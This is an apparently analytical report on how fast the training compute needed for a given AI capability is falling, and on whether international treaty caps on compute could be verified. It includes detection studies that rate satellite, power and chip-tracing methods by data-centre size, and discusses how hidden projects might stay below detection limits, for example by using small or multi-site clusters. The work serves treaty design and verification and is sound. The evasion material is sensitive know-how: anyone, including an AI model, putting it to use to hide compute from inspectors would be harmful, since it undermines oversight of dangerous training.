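The most cited figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (range 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the annual fall as 2- to 6-fold, and most writers round it to 3-fold.

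Anson Ho, who led the study, now trusts it less. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, Ho reports that updated data leave the central figure at 3 but widen the interval to between 1.5 and 64. The study also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

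The study implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Together, these innovations explained less than a factor of 10. Other innovations, whose effects they estimated from the literature, contributed less than another factor of 10. So at small scale, they could account for less than a factor of 100 of the 22,000-fold gain.

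Most of the rest appeared when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network, at several sizes. At 10^15 FLOP, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times less. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

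Gundlach's team extrapolated such curves and added estimates from the literature, which together accounted for a gain of 6,930 times, or 2.2 times a year. Nearly 90 per cent of this gain, measured in logarithms, comes from innovations whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. However, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP to large training runs that used about 10^23.

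### Why scale matters for small hidden runs

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. An organisation that keeps its runs small to avoid inspectors would get only the smaller saving. A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, so small runs seem to have improved far more slowly than the usual figure of 3-fold a year suggests.

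Scale also distorts the long-run rate. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), imagines that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and that nobody improved any method in between. The 2024 study's approach would record a tenfold gain in efficiency over those seven years. But a developer who wanted to match a 2025 model in 2026 would save no compute from that gain, because the 2025 model was already a Transformer. Today's thresholds therefore already reflect some of the measured progress.

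This pattern might not hold under a treaty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute kept growing. Under a lasting limit on compute, such as a treaty cap, they might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Small models do improve, and Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found unusually clean evidence of this in NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. Contestants document every record in full. From GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which the contest is based, the compute needed fell roughly 30-fold in seven years, or 1.6-fold a year. The earlier experiments give almost the same rate, 1.58-fold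 a year, for runs of about 10^18 FLOP.

This kind of progress is a concern for verification. The contest fixes the source of the text and nearly fixes the model's size, so under the formula 6 × N × D, contestants can cut compute mainly by reaching the target with fewer tokens. Most of the gain should therefore be a data saving (k), with compute per example (r) close to 1. Some of the gain may not carry over to larger models. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations probably won't, and Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their methods to this one benchmark.

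### Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher was also lead author on the treaty proposal with the lowest caps.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For a given score, say 30, Scher listed every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so. The slope of a straight line fitted to this frontier, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in compute needed. Scher repeated this for scores from 5 to 65, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

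At the median slope, the required compute fell 16-fold each year, halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average of the slopes, which gave no weight to the highest scores because few models had reached them, was a 57-fold fall each year, or a halving every two months. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, was a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

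Individual slopes ranged from 2 times a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000 times a year at a score of 45. The second figure is so high partly because Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used a great deal of compute, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. It is implausible that the field improved that much in a week. Without the score of 45, the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25 times a year.

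As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher on the index with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That is an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to about 46-fold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as many tokens on the tests, so some of the compute saved in training is used when the model runs. This can't account for the whole saving, because the two models were also about equal before they were trained to reason and follow instructions.

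In the post's comments, one critic said that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded the point, but noted that the drop in the average was large for two models. The critic also argued that a method can't be trusted if it yields anything from 1.2 to nearly 20,000 times a year, even with only the most reliable compute estimates. Scher replied that the spread casts doubt on any exact number, but that most of the slopes are still well above 3.

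Another objection is that later models may score higher without being more capable, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks and questions leak into the training text. Some of the older scores were Artificial Analysis's own estimates, though Scher found similar rates when counting only models released since July 2024. The data also omit secretive developers. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, and including it would have made that slope less steep. The critic concluded that Scher's figure is too high and that 3 is too low.

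Both of them made forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They predicted the smallest amount of compute that would suffice for a score of 65 a year later:

| Forecaster | Central forecast | Fall in one year | 80 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

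The date has passed, but it is hard to tell whether either forecast was right. A fair check needs a 2026 model with a reliable compute estimate and a score on the same ten tests, but developers rarely disclose compute, and Scher expected the index to change its tests over time. Even a clear result might not have separated the two forecasts, because their intervals overlap heavily. If compute had fallen only threefold, to 1.3 × 10^24, Scher's interval would still have contained that value and the critic's would have narrowly missed it. The forecasts show what two well-informed people expected, but they can't yet confirm the high rates.

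### Average models and the most efficient ones

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) helps explain why the estimates differ so much, using a larger dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and separates the effect of compute from progress shared by all developers, advantages particular to one developer, and differences between individual models.

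Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or between 3 and 4 times a year, which agrees with the traditional figure. But when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the smallest training run that reached a modest score, they found that its compute fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. The data cover little more than two years, so those are yearly rates of more than 5 and more than 50. The same models therefore give a rate near Ho's if we follow the average and near Scher's if we follow the minimum.

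An inspector should care more about the minimum compute, because a violator would copy the most efficient method available. But errors easily distort the minimum. If someone underestimates a model's compute, or its developer has tuned it to the test, it will look like the most efficient model of its day. Scher's early drafts estimated a 200-fold efficiency gain per year because of a few wrong entries in the compute database.

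The score was also low, and models had reached it by January 2023. By the end of the period, major developers needed about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP to reach it. At the frontier, compute still explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the best models had improved mainly because their developers used up to 5,000 times more compute.

The compute needed for some abilities may hardly have fallen. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limit they fitted to older models still held for newer ones, with an error below 2 per cent. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. A single yearly rate of decline in the compute needed for all AI abilities hides these differences,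 so a treaty about biological weapons or hacking would need the rate for those abilities.

### The estimates side by side

In the February newsletter, Ho estimated the current rate at about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Ho's review lists two other statistical studies from 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Ho and colleagues.

Byrnes, at the other extreme, credits improvements in the learning algorithm since 2018 with a factor of less than 10, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts designs and less than 1.5 to five other well-known innovations combined, and allows another factor of 2 for everything else. He says he has no experience of training language models, but his figure fits the speedrun results quite well.

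| Estimate | Period | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Scaling law fitted to 231 models; pre-training only | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Experiments extrapolated to large runs | 2.2 | At most 1.5 for small runs |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Small model of fixed size, fixed text and loss | 1.6 | About 2.2 with better data |
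| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Judgement; learning algorithms after the Transformer | 1.3 | None given |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Regression on 809 models, one test | 3 to 4 | Over 5 to over 50 for the smallest runs |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | To 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | To 2025 | Statistical model, combined test scores | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%) |
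| Scher | 2023–2025 | Line through the most efficient models | 16 or 57; overall estimate 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho (2026) | Early 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The low figures mostly measure better learning methods, while the high ones cover everything that helps a developer catch up. I would use Ho's 10 as a working figure for catch-up, but treat it as quite uncertain, as its wide interval suggests, because nobody has good data on post-training.

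### Why falling prices are weaker evidence

The price of a fixed capability has fallen about as fast as the higher estimates of the fall in training compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year, with the yearly rate slowing from 75-fold when a score was first reached to 4.7-fold two years later. OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of a set of doctoral-level science questions at 30 cents a question, and within 18 months GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at 0.04 cents a question.

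These are prices for running a model, and they can fall while training compute stays the same or rises. Chips get cheaper, competition cuts profit margins, some companies sell at a loss, and developers spend extra training compute on small models that are cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For openly released models on one science test, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that prices fell 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

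Training costs can fall faster than the compute needed for a given capability. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly guesses that this 600-fold fall combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware better, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of FLOPs, and together they would reduce it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. Better use of hardware would still help someone evade a limit on the number of chips, since the same run would need fewer of them.

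### Better data and post-training

Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and generate a lot of text with other models. Ho thinks these improvements in data may explain most of the measured progress, and cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the billions of dollars companies spend on data.

Gundlach is more doubtful. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, matched GPT-2's score on a test of everyday reasoning with 3 to 10 times fewer tokens. But part of that gap arose because GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times and its developers did not yet know the best balance of model size and data. Gundlach estimates that better text quality accounts for a gain of 2 to 4 times over the period, though this may be too high if educational pages happen to suit the test.

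Better training text reduces the number of tokens needed, so in these statistics it looks like a gain in sample efficiency even though the learner has not changed. Better text can weaken a compute threshold just as much as a better learner can. A public dataset is also easy to copy, so a hidden project would get the benefit without having to create it.

Post-training is harder to measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ho's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much compute to reach a given score on science and mathematics tests. Studies that count only pre-training compute record this as a pure saving, although the reinforcement learning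 also used compute. The omitted compute was probably small for most models up to 2025, but some, such as Grok 4, used a lot of it for reinforcement learning.

Pre-training progress may have sped up this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss alone doesn't show whether the company found better methods or used more compute. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it did both, because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump is partly a delayed increase in compute, and that part would not reduce the compute needed to reproduce older abilities.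 Pre-training loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

### Distillation and the compute nobody counts

Distillation saves compute because the smaller model, the student, trains on its teacher's good answers from the start and can skip most of the compute-intensive search that gave the teacher its skills. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

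The compute saved by distillation depends on the teacher model. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation reduces the compute needed to match it, but does not let a developer use another 10^25 FLOP to surpass it. As a partial exception, a model can learn from its own answers generated with longer reasoning. This requires no stronger model, but generating the long answers takes compute.

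When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, databases of released models usually list only the compute for the student's own training run. Suppose a company trains a 500-billion-parameter teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. A student trained on those tokens with 5 × 10^24 FLOP performs almost as well. In the database, the compute needed for this capability appears to have fallen 40-fold, but the company used 2.06 × 10^26 FLOP in total, slightly more than it used to train the teacher alone.

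Both numbers are valid, but they apply to different developers. The first developer to reach an ability needs the larger amount of compute, and an inspector has a good chance of noticing a run of that size. Later developers who can use the teacher need only the smaller amount. A treaty cap that everyone obeyed would stop anyone from training a new teacher above the cap, but models from before the treaty would still exist, and a company can't take back parameters it has published.

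Developers seldom say whether they used distillation, so it is unclear how much of the measured progress comes from it. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. Ho is less sure that it explains the fall in training compute, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

### Gains in sample efficiency itself

Little of the measured progress clearly comes from better learning. Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much, and the evidence mostly supports him. Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the progress to more effective use of data rather than of parameters, but that category includes both better text and better learning, and small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result. The speedrun is better evidence because its text does not change. It suggests that small models have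 needed about 1.6 times less compute each year, mostly by learning from fewer tokens. Byrnes's figure for learning algorithms is lower, at 1.3.

At those rates, better learning methods alone would take five to nine years to cut the compute needed tenfold, whereas Ho's figure for all causes together implies one year. A government could get much of the faster rate if it started with a public model to distil from and a good public dataset. A government trying to be first to reach some ability, in secret and with no model to distil from, would have to rely more on the slower rate, unless somebody found a learning method as different from the Transformer as the Transformer was from the LSTM.

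## Detection studies: how small a data centre can be found

A training run that needs less compute can fit into a smaller building. How much that helps someone who breaks a treaty depends on how small a data centre inspectors can find.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks and expect two of them to remain feasible as facilities shrink. Inspectors should still be able to keep monitored chips within the rules, because they watch each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole facility if they can't tell what it is doing. Tracking new chips should also remain possible, since the parties could halt production as a last resort. Both tasks cost more as the threshold falls and more groups become able to break the treaty, but neither becomes infeasible at a particular facility size.

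The search for hidden chips fails when the facilities are small, because they look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings of that size to check. If the parties to a treaty track every chip made after it starts, they only need to search for chips made earlier, but about 20 million H100-equivalents already exist.

### What gives a data centre away

The clearest sign is the cooling equipment. Together, 10,000 H100s give off 10 megawatts of heat, and removing it takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual from above.

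A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble ordinary commercial air conditioning.

Electricity use is a weaker clue. Data centres draw nearly constant power, whereas most businesses use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A facility with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which the United States has millions.

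Inspectors can also learn from building permits, sales records, company documents, informants and whistleblowers. A smaller facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer records, so these sources thin out too, though more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten rate each method for a facility that nobody is trying to hide:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Satellite images | Electricity records | Documents and people |
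|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Partly work | Work |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Partly work |

Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be hard to hide.

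### How solid the 10-megawatt limit is

The satellite ratings are based largely on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had few small data centres and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

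A classifier with a high success rate on known data centres may also flag many other buildings by mistake. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Inspectors would then have 1,000 false alarms to investigate along with any real data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study. The study suggests that detection is possible at that size, but smaller facilities might be found with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they do not disclose. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that those agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles to inspection, and how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

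Other work supports using satellites for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two large sites, in Ajman and Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. Lagonsin's *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026) describes an image with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows heat from the cooling systems and transformers.

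That site was a bitcoin mine, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may struggle to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, though they can give inspectors a reason to visit.

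### Tracing chips to their owners

Sales records let investigators count chips without finding the data centres that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

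Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough but very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's separate survey of data centres had located facilities holding only about 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones and relied on public sources. *AI Chip Owners*, also from Epoch AI, states that its figures for China exclude smuggled chips.

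Smuggling shows how many chips can evade the authorities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. Such a count can show that chips are missing but not where they went.

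The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Smuggled chips may not be in secret data centres, and they are probably spread among many buyers, so the total is weak evidence of the size of any one cluster.

Two governments that shared their records could be much better at finding data centres than outside researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–Chinese agreement on AI. The proposal estimates that the parties could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started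 a year before the deal. The project calls its modelling of covert programmes a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

Even locating 98.5 per cent of today's stock of AI compute would not be enough to enforce a fixed cap on training compute. The missing 1.5 per cent is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed every cap in the proposed treaties if one project controlled them all. The AI Futures Project accepts this gap because it compares a hidden project with the much larger monitored ones, and calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That argument fails once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, as *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges.

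### How much training fits below the limit

At 40 per cent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

| H100s | Training compute in one year | Compared with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Above every proposed treaty cap |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Above California's and New York's thresholds, below the caps of Miotti and Aguirre |
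| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the EU threshold and Al Ramiah's cap |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above Scher's cap |
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | A fifth of Scher's cap, but twice the separate cap on post-training |

If satellites reliably find only facilities of 10,000 H100s or more, outside observation can verify compliance with a cap no lower than roughly 10^26 FLOP. Scher's cap of 10^24 is about a hundred times lower. Someone could exceed it within a year using 80 H100s, which draw about 80 kilowatts. A facility with 10,000 H100s would exceed it in three days. This gap already exists, without any further gain in sample efficiency.

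Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore can't rely on satellites, so the treaty they propose would gather chips into monitored facilities. This still leaves a small gap, because a cluster just below the monitoring threshold of 16 H100s could reach the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in a little over six months.

Outside observers also couldn't verify compliance with Al Ramiah's cap of 10^25 FLOP, since about 800 H100s could exceed it in a year. Exceeding Miotti's and Aguirre's caps of 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about 80,000 H100s, which satellites should find. Both proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s for Miotti and 100,000 for Aguirre, and satellites can see clusters of those sizes. But their licensing requirements start at about 100 H100s for Miotti and 1,000 for Aguirre, and at those sizes inspectors would have to rely on sales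 records and informants to find anyone without a licence.

A gain in compute efficiency would therefore matter most for the higher caps. After a tenfold saving, Miotti and Aguirre would have to lower their caps to 10^26 FLOP. About 8,000 H100s could reach that in a year, and a facility of that size is slightly below the limit for satellite detection. After a hundredfold saving, 800 H100s would be enough. A method that saves data by using more compute, as ensembles usually do, would instead need a larger facility.

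The table assumes one-year runs. A developer with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight years, but better chips and methods would probably let it finish sooner by starting later.

### Better chips and several sites

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment, so the detection limit of 10,000 H100s is in effect a limit on heat. As chips do more computation per watt, a data centre can do more training while staying below that limit. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 megawatts, not counting cooling. It projects 904,000 using 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would be 2.7 times as much computing capacity per megawatt.

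At the projected efficiency, 10 megawatts of equipment could perform about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Performing 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take about 35 kilowatts, roughly the power used by a dozen electric kettles. These figures extrapolate from one site with a mixture of old and new chips, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to its pace.

The totals in the table also depend on the number format used in training. The conversion above uses the H100's 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch defines an H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high. A developer who trained successfully with 8-bit numbers could nearly double every total.

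Training across several sites weakens the link between the size of a training run and the size of a building. Chips working on the same model normally have to exchange large amounts of data, which favours putting them together. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported in February that DeepMind had cut the communication needed between sites a hundredfold. If the remaining efficiency losses are small, ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could do about as much training in a year as one with 10,000, and satellites would probably miss all ten. Ensembles are even easier to spread across sites because their members can train independently.

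In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers can train across sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. They conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and that states can learn only a limited amount about each other's computing without cooperation.

Using more sites gives investigators more chances to find one. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding any given site in a year, and the chances are independent, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. Finding one may lead them to the others, since the sites share suppliers, staff or network connections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work when developers split training over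 small clusters.

A treaty would also need to define a site. Epoch's survey usually counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre. If a treaty applied its limits to each building instead, a developer could stay within them by spreading its chips among the buildings on a campus.

### The comparison with nuclear tests

Negotiators faced a similar detection limit when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Smaller explosions were harder to identify because more earthquakes matched their strength, just as smaller data centres are harder to find because more ordinary buildings resemble them.

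Each government chose its number of inspections, three or seven, by how much uncertainty it could accept, not by a seismological calculation. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but disagreements over verification helped delay that treaty's entry into force until 1990.

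A training run is in one way easier to detect than an explosion, because it lasts for weeks or months rather than an instant, and the chips remain afterwards. But an explosion's seismic waves cross borders, so other countries can record them on their own territory, while a data centre sends out no comparable signal.

The longer-term trend is also worse for AI inspectors than for nuclear test inspectors. An explosion of a given strength shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1963, so better instruments have steadily reduced the size of the smallest test that a treaty can cover. Better satellites might similarly detect smaller data centres, but the training runs that inspectors need to find keep shrinking too. The negotiators of 1963 could leave out underground tests and still ban the rest. If an AI treaty left out facilities too small to detect, each saving in compute would make more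 dangerous training possible in those facilities.

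## Forecasts: when frontier-level training could fall below the thresholds

The date when dangerous training could fit into facilities too small to detect depends partly on what "frontier-level" means. It can mean a fixed level of ability, such as that of the best models of 2025, or whatever the best models can do at the time. The compute needed to match the 2025 models falls every year, while the compute used to train the best current models has been rising.

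The fixed level matters more for a treaty cap, and the moving frontier for reporting rules.

### The time to each threshold

Suppose that matching a given model takes C0 FLOP at the start and that this amount falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is C0/g^t. Setting this equal to a threshold C* and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C0/C*) / ln(g)

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table, which is this reference's own calculation and not a published forecast, uses this figure as C0. Its rates come from the measurements of released models: 1.6 for learning methods in small models, 3 for the traditional estimate, 10 for Ho's estimate, and 16 and 60 for Scher's results.

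| Threshold | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 3.4 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, Al Ramiah's cap) | 8.3 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher's cap) | 13.2 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP (16 H100s running for a year) | 16.6 years | 7.1 years | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |

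The caps of 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose are missing because Grok 4 was already below them.

The count of years starts in July 2025, so almost a year and a half has passed. If g is 3, matching Grok 4 now takes about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the California threshold. If g is 10, it takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The starting value could be wrong in either direction. The largest run may have used more compute than was needed to reach its level. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure speculative. If that much compute would have been enough to match Grok 4, every time in the table shortens by about a year at g = 3 and about six months at g = 10. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cost Anthropic has commented on, Epoch's estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

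On the other hand, today's best models were probably trained with more compute than Grok 4. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. At that pace, a frontier run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Counting from now, matching a model trained with that much compute while staying below a given threshold would take 2.1 years longer than the table shows at g = 3, and one year longer at g = 10.

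The choice of g matters far more than these corrections. Ho's 80 per cent interval for the current rate, 2 to 50, puts the time to 10^24 FLOP between 1.6 and 9 years. Scher's interval for the following year, 2 to 200, gives 1.2 to 9 years. Both conversions assume a constant rate, which is doubtful for the extreme values. The bottom row of the table also requires a 2,500-fold saving, which would bring training down to about a third of the computation that Carlsmith's central figure implies for 20 years of human life. That may be possible, but two or three years of data on released models can't establish it.

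### Keeping up with a moving frontier

A developer who stays below a threshold while others do not will always be somewhat behind. Suppose the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model tenfold a year. The best models of a year ago took a fifth as much compute as today's, and matching them now takes a tenth of that. Each year of delay therefore reduces the compute needed 50-fold. When frontier runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP is one year behind, and one limited to 10^24 FLOP is 1.6 years behind. If better methods cut the compute needed only threefold a year, the delays are 1.4 and 2.3 years.

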